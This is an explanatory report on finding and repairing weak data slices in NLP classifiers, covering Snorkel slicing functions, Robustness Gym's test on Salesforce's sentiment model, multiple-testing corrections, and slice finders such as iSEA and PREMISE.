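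A slicing function marks a group of examples, such as reviews that contain a negation, whereas a labelling function guesses the answer, such as whether a review is favourable. A 2019 post by the Stanford AI Lab presented slicing functions as a new addition to Snorkel. In its example, a model judges whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. If the model did worse when the word was a noun, a developer could mark those examples.

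Both kinds of function are noisy, meaning that they include some examples they shouldn't and miss others. `has_negation` marks "not only funny but moving", where "not" doesn't reverse the sentiment, and misses "fails to amuse". One rule in Chen and colleagues' appendix, meant for sentences with the word "or", searches for those two letters anywhere, so it would also catch "for" and "word". Another, for negation, compares single characters with a list of whole words, so it would never mark a sentence. Chen and colleagues report a result for the negation slice, so the code they ran must have differed from the printed version.

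Labelling functions that overlap, meaning they mark the same example, can give it conflicting labels. Snorkel resolves these conflicts by estimating each function's accuracy from how often the functions agree, without using any correct labels. Overlapping slicing functions don't contradict each other, since a review can be long and also contain a negation. But the model may need to treat long reviews differently from negated ones, and it has to make a single prediction for a review that is both.

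### How the model uses the marks

Chen and colleagues handle noise and overlap inside the network, in five steps. The formulas are for a task with two possible labels.

1. **Shared network.** A network turns the text x into an embedding z. For text they used BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018.
2. **Membership heads.** For each slice i, a small added layer, or head, computes a number qᵢ from z. It is positive if the example looks like a member of the slice and negative if it doesn't. The slicing function supplies the training target, so the loss is ℓ_ind = Σᵢ CE(qᵢ, λᵢ(x)). CE is cross-entropy, the negative-logarithm loss described earlier.
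3. **Slice experts.** Each slice has its own matrix Wᵢ, which gives a slice-specific version of the embedding, rᵢ = Wᵢz. A prediction head g, which all the slices share, turns rᵢ into a guess at the task's label, pᵢ = g(rᵢ). Only examples that the slicing function marked count towards this loss: ℓ_pred = Σᵢ λᵢ(x) · CE(pᵢ, y), where y is the correct label. Because the slices share g, anything peculiar to one slice has to go into its rᵢ.
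4. **Attention.** The network combines the experts in a weighted sum, z′ = Σᵢ aᵢrᵢ, with weights a = softmax(q + |p|). Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so the weights are positive and add up to 1. The sum includes a "base slice" that contains every example.
5. **Final prediction.** A last head h predicts the label from z′, with loss ℓ_base = CE(h(z′), y). Training minimises ℓ_base + ℓ_ind + ℓ_pred.

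Suppose a short review contains a negation. The negation slice's score is q + |p| = 2.0 + 1.5 = 3.5. The base slice's score is 3.0 + 0.2 = 3.2, and the long-review slice's is −3.0 + 0.5 = −2.5. Softmax gives the negation expert 57% of the weight, the base expert 42% and the long-review expert almost nothing.

The term |p| measures how confident an expert is, not whether it is right. If the long-review expert were very confident about this short review, with |p| = 7, its score would be 4.0 and it would get 49% of the weight. Chen and colleagues consider weighting by confidence an advantage, because a confident expert can make up for a noisy membership head. But it can also give weight to an expert whose slice doesn't include the example.

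The slicing functions are needed only for training. Once the model is in use, the membership heads predict which examples belong to each slice, which helps if a rule is slow to run or depends on private data. The heads can also include examples that the rule misses. Researchers at Amazon trained a slice on commands containing the word "email", and the model assigned "write sms to our friends" to that slice with high confidence.

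Chen and colleagues first tested the mechanism on an artificial problem with points on a plane. A straight line separated more than 95% of the points correctly, and two small dents in the boundary served as the slices. A plain network scored an F1 of 52.9 on one dent and 68.8 on the other. Slice-based learning raised these to 91.2 and 81.3, and overall F1 rose from 96.6 to 97.9. So the method works if the slices follow a different pattern and the functions mark the right points, but neither condition is guaranteed in real text.

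### Results on two text datasets

Chen and colleagues tested slice-based learning on two language tasks. In CoLA (the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability), a model judges whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable. They scored CoLA by Matthews correlation, where 0 is no better than chance and 100 is perfect. In RTE (Recognizing Textual Entailment), a two-way form of NLI, a model judges whether or not a premise entails a hypothesis.

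The researchers compared slice-based learning with the plain model and three other methods. A mixture of experts trains a separate copy of the whole model for each slice, plus a network that weighs the copies' predictions. Hard parameter sharing gives each slice its own prediction head on one shared network, with no attention step to combine them. The hand-tuned version of hard parameter sharing also multiplies the loss on slices where the plain model scored at least five points below its overall score, and the researchers tried multipliers of 2, 20, 50 and 100. The table gives averages over five runs, with standard deviations in brackets. Slice gains are in points over the plain model.

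| Method | Extra parameters (CoLA, RTE) | CoLA overall | CoLA slice gain: largest, average | RTE overall (F1) | RTE slice gain: largest, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT | none | 57.8 (1.3) | | 67.0 (1.6) | |
| Hard parameter sharing | 12%, 10% | 57.4 (2.1) | 12.7, 1.1 (printed without a sign) | 67.9 (1.8) | 12.7, 2.9 |
| Hand-tuned loss weights | 12%, 10% | 57.9 (1.2) | 6.3, 0.4 | 69.4 (1.8) | 10.7, 4.2 |
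| Mixture of experts | 100%, 100% | 57.2 (0.9) | 20.0, 1.3 | 69.2 (1.5) | 10.9, 3.9 |
| Slice-based learning | 12%, 10% | 58.3 (0.7) | 19.0, 2.5 | 69.5 (0.8) | 10.9, 4.6 |

Slice-based learning had the best overall score and the best average slice gain on both tasks, but most of the margins are small. On CoLA it beat the plain model by half a point, which is within the variation between runs. The 2.5-point gain on RTE is about three standard errors, so random variation in training probably doesn't explain it. But all five runs used the same test set of about 275 pairs, so the gain amounts to roughly seven pairs. Hand-tuned weights came within 0.1 points of slice-based learning on RTE. The better reason to prefer slice-based learning to hand-tuning is that it needed no search for weights and varied less between runs.

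The largest slice gains mean even less. On a slice with a tenth of the RTE test pairs, or about 28, a gain of 10.9 points would be about three more correct answers. Picking the largest of about ten gains also favors lucky results. Hard parameter sharing had the largest gain on RTE, and Chen and colleagues attributed that method's improvements largely to chance.

The abstract reports improvements of "up to 19.0 F1 on slices and 4.6 F1 overall", but the 19.0 is a gain in Matthews correlation on one CoLA slice, and the 4.6 is the average gain across the RTE slices. The overall RTE score rose by 2.5.

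It is also unclear how many parameters slice-based learning adds. Chen and colleagues write that each slice adds 7% to BERT, but their appendix lists eleven slicing functions for CoLA and ten for RTE, and the total increases were only 12% and 10%, which would fit about 1% per slice. The 100% increase for a mixture of experts seems to be for one slice, since each slice needs its own copy of the model. With ten slices, slice-based learning would therefore save far more parameters than the table suggests.

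The text experiments didn't include the most obvious repair, training on more examples. Stanford DAWN's *Massive Multi-Task Learning with Snorkel MeTaL* (2019) describes training one model on several language tasks together, which raised accuracy on RTE by 5.8 points, to 82.3. The metric and data split differ from those of Chen and colleagues, so the two gains aren't directly comparable. Still, RTE has only about 2,250 training pairs, so extra data from related tasks may have helped more than marking slices.

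Chen and colleagues also used slicing in an entry to SuperGLUE, a benchmark of difficult language tasks, and credit it with adding 2.7 points to the overall score. The Stanford AI Lab's post reported a gain of 4.0 points on the same benchmark, but that came from combining slicing functions with labelling functions and edited copies of training examples.

### Trying it at Amazon and Apple

Wang, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Slice-Aware Representations with Mixture of Attentions*, repeated the CoLA test at Amazon with two slices, long sentences and questions. Their plain model was weak on both, with an F1 of 0.60 on long sentences and 0.65 on questions, against 0.70 overall. Slice-based learning raised F1 to 0.71 on long sentences and 0.72 on questions, while overall F1 fell to 0.69.

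The gains nearly vanished on Matthews correlation, which they also reported. It rose from 0.18 to 0.20 on long sentences and from 0.22 to 0.24 on questions. Matthews correlation is probably the better guide, because it also counts how well a model recognises unacceptable sentences, whereas F1 can rise simply because the model calls more sentences acceptable. Their plain model was also much weaker than the one Chen and colleagues used, with an overall correlation of 0.24 instead of 0.578, so it should have had more room for repair.

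They then tried identifying what a user wants from a voice command, a task with 64 labels. The attention formula didn't work because it needs |p| to be a single number, which is true only when there are two possible labels. Standard three-way NLI would have the same problem. With membership scores alone, accuracy rose by about two points on each of three slices: short commands, commands containing "time" and commands containing "email". The plain model had already scored 73% or 74% on each slice, against 74% overall, so none was a failure group.

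The most realistic test used live traffic from a commercial voice assistant. In *Handling Long-Tail Queries with Slice-Aware Conversational Systems*, Wang, Kim and colleagues (2021) marked 20 rare kinds of request, such as buying a book, for a model that chooses which application should handle each request. The model was more than 99% accurate overall but 1.45 points worse on the rare requests, and slice-based learning narrowed that gap by about 0.1 points. Accuracy was measured against the existing system's choices, so it doesn't show whether users got what they wanted.

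This experiment did compare slice-based learning with a simple alternative, repeating the rare examples more often in training. Repetition made 12 of the 20 request types worse, by 2.4 points on average and by 21 points in one case. Slice-based learning made five worse, by 0.2 points on average. Its largest gain was only two points, on the weakest type, where accuracy had been just over 72%. For this product, the method was a safer way to adjust training, but it left the weakest type mostly unrepaired. The researchers also warned that a model covering 200 rare request types would need a membership head and an expert for each one.

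Ré and colleagues report a far larger gain at Apple, where one production system improved by more than 50 F1 points on a slice of rare queries with complicated ambiguities, using the same training data. Chen and colleagues put the best production gain at 40 points and call the evidence anecdotal. Neither paper gives the size of the slice or compares the result with another method, and Ré is an author of both. The gain may be real, since a model can fail almost completely on a rare kind of query and then learn it, but outsiders could not check it.

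*Slice-Aware Neural Ranking* (2020) also applied slicing functions to models that rank candidate answers to a question, with rules for questions on which such models do worse than average. Snorkel's open-source library included a ready-made slice-aware classifier, but the commercial product that followed uses slices mainly to inspect data and track performance. According to Snorkel AI's *Using data slices*, slices "cannot be directly used for model training".

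### Who knew where the weak spots were?

Slice-based learning assumes that somebody already knows the slice and can write a rule for it. Chen and colleagues say they took most of their text slices from an independent error analysis by Kim, Patel and colleagues (2019), *Probing What Different NLP Tasks Teach Machines about Function Word Comprehension*. That study tested which kind of training best teaches a network words such as "but", "who" and "without"; it didn't audit the mistakes BERT made on CoLA or RTE. Kim and colleagues chose those words because they matter to a sentence's meaning and had been little studied. They built nine sets of test sentences, mostly by editing existing ones, as in "Rooms very clean but smelled very fresh", where "but" makes no sense.

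Chen and colleagues turned each theme into a crude rule. For misplaced conjunctions, they made three slices, one each for sentences containing "and", "but" or "or", though most such sentences use the word correctly. For negation, they used a list of words from a grammar website they found through a web search. They left out "why" and "how" questions in CoLA and spatial expressions in RTE because the datasets had too few examples. A known weakness could therefore still be too rare to repair this way.

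Only the slices based on premise or hypothesis length came from their own look at the RTE model's errors. They call these slices "intuitive", reasoning that key information is harder to find in a long premise. They don't describe any of their text slices as surprising. For both datasets they report how much performance on each slice improved over the plain model, but not how badly the plain model had done on it, so a reader can't tell which slices were failure groups.

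Marking a weak spot did not always help repair it. On RTE, every slice improved except the one for negation, which fell by less than a point, although negation is among the first weaknesses a researcher would suspect in NLI. On CoLA, both slice-based learning and the mixture of experts overfitted on sentences ending in an adverb, fitting those training examples too closely to do well on new ones.

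Yang and colleagues later automated much of the rule-writing with a program that drafts and refines the language model's prompt from a keyword or a description. The idea for the slice still has to come from outside the program. Engineers at Apple got their ideas by reading the logs of a running product, using search tools outside Overton.

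## What did Robustness Gym add, and what did it find in a commercial sentiment model?

A team with no product logs to search and no suspicion about where its model fails could instead collect other people's ideas for slices and test them all. Goel, Rajani and colleagues, from Stanford, Salesforce and the University of North Carolina, presented a toolkit for doing this with language models in *Robustness Gym* (2021). One of them, Christopher Ré, had also worked on slice-based learning.

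Goel and colleagues had two main complaints about existing practice. Most tools ran only one or two kinds of test, so developers who wanted several kinds had to write code to combine tools. Developers also rarely published their results. In September 2020, Goel's team collected the description pages of all 3,301 models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and found that only 197 of the models (6%) came with any evaluation results.

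### Four kinds of test in one toolkit

Robustness Gym combined four kinds of test, shown here for film reviews.

| Kind | What the tester does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subpopulation | Selects existing examples by a rule | Reviews under 50 words |
| Transformation | Edits examples to see whether the model still responds correctly | Replacing words with synonyms |
| Attack | Looks for edits that make the model fail | Adding "aabbccaa" to the end of a review so that the model calls it favourable |
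| Evaluation set | Brings in other examples or writes new ones | Reviews written in the style of a newspaper columnist |

Goel and colleagues call the result of any of these a slice, although only a subpopulation is a subset of the original dataset. Subpopulations also take the least computation to test, because the developer can reuse predictions the model has already made, while an attack may need many new predictions for each example.

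A developer works through four steps:

1. **Cached operations** compute extra information about each example and store it alongside. One of them runs spaCy, the library that Errudite also used, so that later rules can look up its output without running it again.
2. **Slice builders** use the text and the stored information to make slices. Ready-made ones select examples by phrase, length or a numerical score.
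3. A **test bench** holds a collection of slices with a version number, and records which dataset each slice came from and which builders produced it. A colleague can then rerun the same tests on a new model.
4. A **report** lists the model's scores on every slice, the slice's size, and how often each label occurs in the data and in the predictions.

For NLI, a developer interested in gender bias can collect the pairs with a female pronoun in the hypothesis in two lines:

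```
subpopulations = HasPhrase(['her', 'she'])
slices = subpopulations(snli, ['hypothesis'])
```

This finds the pairs but doesn't show whether the model is biased. Every sentence in the slice mentions a person or an animal, and the model may be more or less accurate on such sentences than on others, regardless of the pronoun. The developer would also need to compare the slice with one for "he" and "his".

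An expert might suspect that a model treats similar length as a sign of entailment. For this, the expert writes a function, `len_diff`, that returns the difference in length between premise and hypothesis, and asks for the pairs in the top 10%:

```
s = ScoreSubpopulation(intervals=[('90%','100%')], score_fn=len_diff)
```

For "Two dogs are running through a field" and "There are animals outdoors", the score is 7 − 4 = 3. If the suspicion is right, the model should miss more entailments in this slice than elsewhere. A percentile rule returns about a tenth of the data even if the lengths hardly differ, so the developer should check the scores as well as the accuracy.

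In both examples, the user starts with a suspicion, as with Errudite's queries. A beginner could do without one by choosing a task, a dataset and a model from menus and clicking a button for the standard report.

### The standard report on BERT

Goel and colleagues published the standard report for a BERT model trained on SNLI, the Stanford dataset of caption pairs. The rules come largely from earlier NLI research, including papers that introduced challenge sets.

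| Test | Kind | Pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | Evaluation set | 9,840 | 90.9% |
| Negation in the premise | Subpopulation | 39 | 79.5% |
| Preposition of time in the hypothesis | Subpopulation | 106 | 87.7% |
| Quantifier in the hypothesis | Subpopulation | 170 | 88.2% |
| Low overlap in sentence structure | Subpopulation | 2,100 | 90.2% |
| Low overlap in words | Subpopulation | 2,040 | 90.5% |
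| Negation in the hypothesis | Subpopulation | 109 | 90.8% |
| Possessive preposition in the hypothesis | Subpopulation | 585 | 90.9% |
| High overlap in words | Subpopulation | 1,980 | 92.7% |
| High overlap in sentence structure | Subpopulation | 1,990 | 93.2% |
| BAE, an attack that uses BERT to choose its edits | Attack | 2,920 | 80.3% |
| Random word edits | Transformation | 9,840 | 82.3% |
| Synonyms | Transformation | 9,840 | 75.4% |
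| Keyboard errors | Transformation | 9,140 | 65.8% |

The model's clearest weakness is handling typing errors. They lowered its accuracy by 25 points on more than 9,000 pairs, so chance can't explain the drop. The model also answered "contradiction" for 44% of the misspelled pairs, although only a third were contradictions.

The synonym result is harder to interpret because an automatic edit can change the right answer. If a program turns "Two dogs are running" into "Two dogs are operating", a person might no longer agree with the original label, but the toolkit still uses it. Goel and colleagues don't report human accuracy on the edited pairs. In the attack result, 58% of the pairs are labeled "neutral", compared with 33% in the full set, so part of the gap between 80.3% and 90.9% may come from the different mix of labels.

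Most subpopulations are within three points of the overall score. BERT's 90.8% accuracy on pairs with negation in the hypothesis may hide a weakness, because 61% of those pairs are contradictions, and a model that always answered "contradiction" would get those right. The F1 score for the slice is 86.0, nearly five points lower, which suggests that BERT did worse on the less common labels.

Negation in the premise is the only subpopulation with a large drop, and it has only 39 pairs. BERT got eight of them wrong.

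Goel and colleagues also tested systems that link names in a text to Wikipedia pages. On one dataset, a rule that always chose the most popular candidate beat the commercial services of Google, Microsoft and Amazon. All seven news summarisation systems they tested did worse on the same slices, such as articles whose reference summary left out most of the content.

### Three hours with Salesforce's sentiment team

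The test closest to ordinary use was on Einstein, a sentiment system that Salesforce sold as part of its cloud services. One member of the team that built it joined a three-hour video session. Guiding the participant remotely proved difficult, so a researcher shared a screen and ran all the tests. They used the team's evaluation data and an ordinary laptop. They could send the model texts and get predictions, but couldn't inspect or retrain it.

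Before the session, the participant said the team mostly relied on a private validation set and mainly wanted to know about bias towards identity groups. The session then went as follows:

1. **Identity words.** The team had already checked how the model handled mentions of race, gender, religion and ethnicity, so the researchers began by verifying this. They made slices for nine identity words and found no drop below the model's average on any of them.
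2. **Topic words.** After talking to the participant, they tried slices of texts containing words specific to a topic. The model did poorly on some topics, with drops of up to 18%.
3. **Typing errors and paraphrases.** The participant pointed out kinds of noisy input that the team wanted to know more about. Four transformations that imitated typing errors and paraphrases lowered performance by 6%.
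4. **Outside data.** On a public sentiment dataset that the researchers downloaded during the session, performance was 5% lower.

They tested 172 subpopulations, four transformations and one outside dataset, and reported that performance "degraded significantly" on 12 of the subpopulations. VentureBeat's *Salesforce researchers release framework to test NLP model robustness* gave the number as 16, apparently by adding the four transformations. The original paper's abstract gives the drops as "18%+", but in the account of the session 18% is the largest drop, not the smallest.

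The team's suspicion was not confirmed, and the problems turned up where it had not been looking. This is the best argument for the toolkit, but Goel and colleagues leave out the details needed to judge it. They don't name the topics or give the size of any slice, the model's overall score, or the share of its errors that the 12 slices covered. They also don't make clear whether 18% means percentage points or a fraction of the overall score.

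The result for identity words also doesn't show that the model was unbiased. Suppose a model has a 10% error rate overall and a 20% error rate on texts with a certain word. With 50 such texts, a test at the usual 5% level would miss the difference 44% of the time. A model can also be as accurate on texts about one religion as on other texts and still be biased, for example if every mistake it makes on them is to call them unfavourable.

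Afterwards, the participant rated the toolkit 5 out of 5 for ease of use and said the team was very likely to adopt it. This was one person's opinion, given to the toolkit's creators, and the participant hadn't operated the tool. The participant also rated attacks 5 out of 5 for usefulness, although the account of the session doesn't describe any.

### How many of the 172 would fail by chance?

A long list of slices will include some that look bad by chance, like the hundred rare words in the invented example. This is the multiple-testing problem, and the BERT report has it on a small scale.

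To test a single slice, a researcher calculates the p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this bad if the model were really no worse there than elsewhere. By convention, a p-value below 5% counts as significant. If BERT's true error rate on pairs with a negated premise were its overall 9.1%, it would get eight or more of the 39 wrong about 2.2% of the time, so this result counts as significant. But the report has nine subpopulations, and the chance that at least one of nine unrelated slices would look this bad is 1 − 0.978⁹, or about 18%.

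A researcher who already suspected negation, which Goel and colleagues describe as a well-known difficulty in NLI, would have looked at only two slices, one for the premise and one for the hypothesis. The chance of so bad a result in either is about 4%, so the same eight errors are stronger evidence for that researcher than for one who read down the list.

The Salesforce list had 172 entries. Testing each at the 5% level would flag about 172 × 0.05 = 8.6 slices even if the model did equally well on all of them. The researchers reported 12 slices. If the slices were unrelated, chance alone would produce 12 or more about 15% of the time.

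That calculation assumes they tested only for drops. A two-sided test also flags slices on which the model does unusually well, so only about 4.3 of the false alarms would be drops, and 12 drops would then be hard to attribute to chance. But Goel and colleagues report no test, p-value or correction for the number of slices, so "significantly" may have meant "by a lot".

If it did, how often large drops appear by chance depends on the size of the slices. Suppose the model was 90% accurate on every kind of text, and all 172 slices were the same size. The table gives the number of slices that would still show a drop of 18 percentage points or more.

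| Texts in each slice | Slices with a drop of 18 points or more, by chance |
|---|---|
| 10 | 12 |
| 20 | 2 |
| 30 | 0.3 |
| 50 | 0.05 |

The whole finding could be noise if each slice had ten texts, but a single drop of 18 points would be convincing if each had 50. A word that marks one topic could easily occur in only ten or twenty texts. Reporting the slice sizes would have resolved most of the doubt.

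### Correcting for a long list

The simplest correction, named after Carlo Bonferroni, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 172 tests, each slice needs a p-value below 0.0003. This almost rules out false alarms, but it also misses real failures. On a slice of 39 pairs, eight errors are enough to show an error rate significantly above BERT's overall rate in a single test, but it takes 12 when there are 172 tests.

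The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among the slices it flags, rather than the chance of any false alarm. The researcher ranks the slices by p-value, from lowest to highest, and finds the last rank k at which the p-value is no higher than 0.05 × k ÷ 172. All slices up to that rank count as findings. The 12 topics would have passed if the twelfth-lowest p-value had been at most 0.0035, and on average fewer than one of them would have been a false alarm.

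Corrections for multiple tests were known before 2021 but weren't routine. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018), on a tool for finding slices in tables, compared Bonferroni's correction, Benjamini–Hochberg and a third method that takes advantage of testing the most likely slices first. *FreaAI* (2021), on another slice-finding tool, listed corrections as something still to investigate. FreaAI's slices overlapped, so the tests weren't independent. The same probably applied at Salesforce, where a text could contain several of the words. Overlap doesn't change the expected 8.6 false alarms, but it makes them come in clusters, so 12 would be less surprising.

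Another solution is to search for weak slices in one part of the data and test them in another. *SubROC* (2025) describes a tool that does this and then applies a correction that remains valid when slices overlap. The Salesforce team could have scanned all 172 slices on half its texts and retested only the 12 worst on the other half. Testing 12 slices at the 5% level would produce at most 0.6 false alarms on average. But each slice would be half as large, a serious loss if a topic has only 20 texts.

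Retesting those 12 on the same texts would not solve the problem. In their paper on *meval*, a statistical toolkit for medical imaging, Sutariya and Petersen (2025) warn against choosing which groups to test after seeing the results, because a group chosen for its low score will probably look significant too.

### A library in place of a hypothesis

Scanning ready-made slices removed part of the work of forming a hypothesis. The Salesforce team didn't have to guess which topics the model handled badly, because the scan produced a list of words with a score for each. But somebody still had to suggest that topics might matter, and that idea came from a conversation with a person who knew the product.

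A slice found this way is easy to describe because every text in it contains a known word. However, that word may not be the reason for the failure. Texts that mention a sport, for instance, may also be shorter or more sarcastic than the rest.

The library also records other researchers' hypotheses. The BERT report includes negation and overlap slices because people had already suspected those weaknesses. Goel and colleagues advise starting with generic tests and moving to targeted ones, and checking many slices early on before concentrating on the weak ones. This is sensible if the early scan only suggests what to test next, but at Salesforce the early scan was also the published result.

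Later work tested fewer slices, so that a real failure didn't have to be as extreme to survive correction for the number of tests. *Context-Aware Testing* (Rauba, Ruiz Luyten and colleagues, 2024) treats every slice as an implicit hypothesis and has a language model propose a few that make sense for the problem. For a medical prediction model, it suggested elderly patients and patients with several illnesses. Accuracy for patients aged 72 or over differed from the average by 19 points, while for patients with several illnesses the difference was under three points and not significant. However, the data in that example was a table, in which "aged 72 or over" is a condition on a column.

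In text, a ready-made slice must be something a program can pick out. For sarcasm, Goel and colleagues could only suggest having people find the examples by hand. A year later, some of the same Stanford group wrote in Hazy Research's *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino* (2022) that many slices are "hidden" because no label marks them and a program can't easily extract them from the raw data. Their example was vintage cars in a collection of photographs that nobody had labelled by age.

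## Could a search over words expose errors nobody had suspected?

When data is in a table, a program can search every column for a model's weak spots without anyone suggesting where to look. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* describes Slice Finder, a tool that Chung, Kraska and colleagues built for this. A slice is a condition on a column, such as "education = doctorate", or several conditions joined by "and". They tested the tool on a model that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.

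Slice Finder begins with single conditions. For each one it compares the model's average loss inside the slice with its average loss on everyone else, and requires the difference to be statistically significant. In a table of 30,000 people even a trivial difference can pass that test, so the program also computes an effect size, which expresses the difference relative to how much the losses vary:

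effect size = √2 × (mean loss inside − mean loss outside) ÷ √(variance inside + variance outside)

By convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If a slice passes both tests, the program reports it and doesn't divide it any further. It adds a second condition to the slices that failed, then a third, until it has found as many problem slices as the user asked for.

On the census data, the largest problem slice was married people (14,065 people, effect size 0.58). The program also flagged 94 people whose capital gain was exactly $3,103 (effect size 0.87), a group an analyst would be unlikely to think of checking.

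### Too many words

A program can treat text as a table with one yes/no column for each word in the vocabulary, but the number of columns is a problem. The census table has 162 columns when every value has its own, according to *SliceLine* (Sagadeeva and Boehm, 2021), a paper on a faster slice finder. One set of questions about images, discussed below, would need 5,351 columns, one for each different word.

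| Data | Yes/no columns | Possible pairs | Possible triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census table | 162 | 13,041 at most | 695,520 at most |
| Questions about images | 5,351 | 14.3 million | 25.5 billion |

In *Label-Descriptive Patterns and Their Application to Characterizing Classification Errors*, Hedderich, Fischer and colleagues (2022) wanted to compare Slice Finder with their own method for text. They left Slice Finder out because it hadn't finished a single run after 12 hours.

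Programs usually limit the search by setting a minimum support, the smallest number of examples a combination of conditions must contain. A combination can't contain more examples than its rarest condition does, so a program that discards a rare condition can also discard every combination that includes it. Sagadeeva and Boehm ran SliceLine on a dataset with 192 million rows and 75.6 million yes/no columns, each representing a condition. When they required a combination to contain at least 1% of the rows, only 209 columns were left, and searching combinations of up to six conditions took under 45 minutes on a cluster of computers.

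SliceLine ranks the surviving slices by a score that trades error rate against size:

score = α × (slice error rate ÷ overall error rate − 1) − (1 − α) × (1 ÷ support − 1)

With α at 0.95, the value used in most of their experiments, the negated sentences in the invented table at the start of this report score 2.3 and the long sentences 0.1. The four sentences with "however" score −8.7, even though they have the highest error rate of the three groups. A developer would want this ranking, and it is much better than the one Errudite's query suggestions would give.

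But in text, a support rule removes most words from the search. Among 10,000 short reviews, a 1% rule removes every word that occurs in fewer than 100 of them, which is nearly the whole vocabulary, and leaves mostly common words such as "the" and "very". The search would miss a failure tied to a rare name or topic unless something else linked the examples.

### iSEA: a forest as a sieve

iSEA, which Yuan and colleagues built at New York University and Salesforce, deals with the size of the vocabulary by using one machine-learning model to choose which words to test. It works in five steps:

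1. Label each text 1 if the classifier got it wrong and 0 if it got it right.
2. Train a random forest to predict that label from the words and the two- and three-word phrases in the text. A random forest is a collection of decision trees that vote. The trees here are shallow, so each one asks at most three questions in a row, such as "Does the text contain 'island'?"
3. Keep only the words and phrases that helped the forest predict errors. This usually leaves fewer than 500.
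4. For each survivor, and for combinations of them, collect the texts that contain it and measure the classifier's error rate on them. Keep the group if it holds at least 5% of the texts and its error rate is above the overall rate.
5. Compute a p-value for each group, and a 95% confidence interval for its error rate by resampling its texts many times.

The forest acts only as a filter, and the groups a user sees come from the direct counts in step 4, so anyone can check them. Five hundred words make about 125,000 pairs, which a computer can test quickly. The paper first limits a rule to two conditions but later mentions combinations of three.

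A shallow tree tends to split first on words that predict errors by themselves, so this filter can miss two words that predict errors only in combination. The p-values are also too low, because the forest picked these words for their link with errors, apparently on the same texts, and Yuan and colleagues describe no correction for the number of groups tested.

The 5% threshold excludes many possible rules. In the paper's Twitter example, iSEA lists a rule for the phrase "kim jong un", which would have to appear in at least one in 20 tweets to meet that threshold. Either the test tweets cluster around a few news stories, or the demonstration used a lower threshold.

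### "Island", "isis" and three interviews

Yuan and colleagues illustrate iSEA with two scenarios they label hypothetical. The classifiers and datasets are real, but the users are invented.

In one scenario, a developer called Alice trains DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on NLI pairs from government documents. It gets 80% of the government test pairs right but only 72% of pairs from travel writing. iSEA puts "island" at the top of its list of error-prone words. Only 15 of the training pairs contain the word, so the model seems not to have learned about islands.

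Alice then reads the errors. In one, the model failed to connect a "botanical estate" with "many flowers". In another, it seemed to lack the information that Milos, a Greek island, isn't in Africa. In a third, it failed to infer that a "financial center" has banks. Unfamiliar vocabulary doesn't explain the third error, because "financial" appears more than 1,000 times in the training data. The group was easy to describe and had a high error rate, but these three errors had at least two causes, and the word "island" wasn't one of them. Alice decides to train the model on more geography, which would probably help with the Milos error but not the one about banks.

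In the other scenario, a product manager, Bob, checks a public sentiment model on tweets. iSEA also uses SHAP values, which estimate how far each word in a text pushed the model towards a label. The word "isis" made an unfavourable prediction more likely, but some of the tweets containing it only reported the news and had a neutral label. The training tweets came from 2013 to 2016 and the test tweets from 2017. Few of the training tweets mentioned the group. In this case the word itself probably did cause some of the errors.

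Yuan and colleagues also interviewed three research engineers for 45 minutes each and watched them use iSEA on the Twitter data. All three completed the task. Two named the list of discovered rules among the most useful features, and two noticed groups in which the labels themselves might be wrong. The engineers spent most of their time reading individual tweets. One found some rules hard to interpret, such as those built on prepositions.

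The interviews show that experts can use the tool and find its suggestions a helpful place to start. They don't show that it finds more errors than the experts would have found without it, because nobody worked without it and the paper lists no failure that an expert discovered and then confirmed. Yuan and colleagues write that the rules "do not reveal the underlying reason for the errors".

### PREMISE: patterns that save bits

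Hedderich and colleagues wanted to avoid long lists of overlapping rules. Their algorithm, PREMISE, keeps a pattern of words if the pattern shortens the description of the data, instead of using thresholds for support or error rate. It follows the minimum description length principle, which treats the best explanation of data as the one that compresses it most.

Suppose we want to send a list of the examples that contain a certain word to someone who already knows which examples the classifier got wrong. A single list is about as short as any if the word is spread evenly over right and wrong answers, but if the word is concentrated among the errors, separate lists for the errors and the correct answers are shorter in total.

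Suppose there are 1,000 examples, 100 of them errors, and a word occurs in 20. There are C(1000, 20) ways to choose 20 examples out of 1,000, so a single list of the examples containing the word takes log₂ C(1000, 20), or 138.0 bits. If k of the 20 are errors, separate lists for the errors and the correct examples take log₂ C(100, k) + log₂ C(900, 20 − k) bits.

| Errors among the 20 examples | Bits for the two lists | Bits saved |
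|---|---|---|
| 18 | 64.7 + 18.6 = 83.4 | 54.6 |
| 10 | 44.0 + 76.3 = 120.3 | 17.7 |
| 2 | 12.3 + 123.9 = 136.2 | 1.8 |

The bottom row shows a word on which the classifier fails 10% of the time, the same as everywhere else, so separating the lists gains almost nothing.

Describing a pattern also takes bits, because the recipient must learn which word the two lists refer to. Picking one word out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, and the other terms in the paper's formula bring the total to roughly 25. The word with 18 errors easily saves more than that. The word with 10 errors doesn't, although its error rate is 50%, five times the average. If the dataset were ten times larger, with the word in 200 examples and 100 of them errors, the saving would be about ten times larger and the description only slightly longer, so PREMISE would keep the word. In a small dataset, the method will therefore miss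 some real failure groups.

A pattern with several words also saves bits by replacing several separate lists with one. If two words always appear together in the same 20 examples, describing them separately takes 276 bits, while describing them as a single pattern takes about 136, even if only two of the 20 are errors. Compression alone would therefore favor any common phrase, whether or not the classifier makes more errors on it. To prevent this, PREMISE first applies Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability that a pattern would be so concentrated among the errors by chance, and considers only patterns with a probability below 1%.

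The search starts with no patterns. In each round the program considers single words, pairs of words, existing patterns with one more word, and mergers of two existing patterns. It adds whichever saves the most bits and stops when no candidate saves any. A pattern can also include alternatives, such as "what" with any one of "color", "colors" and "colour". The program finds alternatives among each word's five nearest neighbours in word embeddings that are independent of the classifier under study, and accepts them only if they rarely occur in the same text.

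### Recovering planted patterns

Hedderich and colleagues first tested PREMISE on data where they already knew which word patterns went with the errors. They took about 3,400 sentences from a standard collection of English text, inserted each of 12 random word combinations into about 150 sentences, and marked those sentences as errors. They then varied the length of the patterns and added noise, for example by marking some sentences without a pattern as errors.

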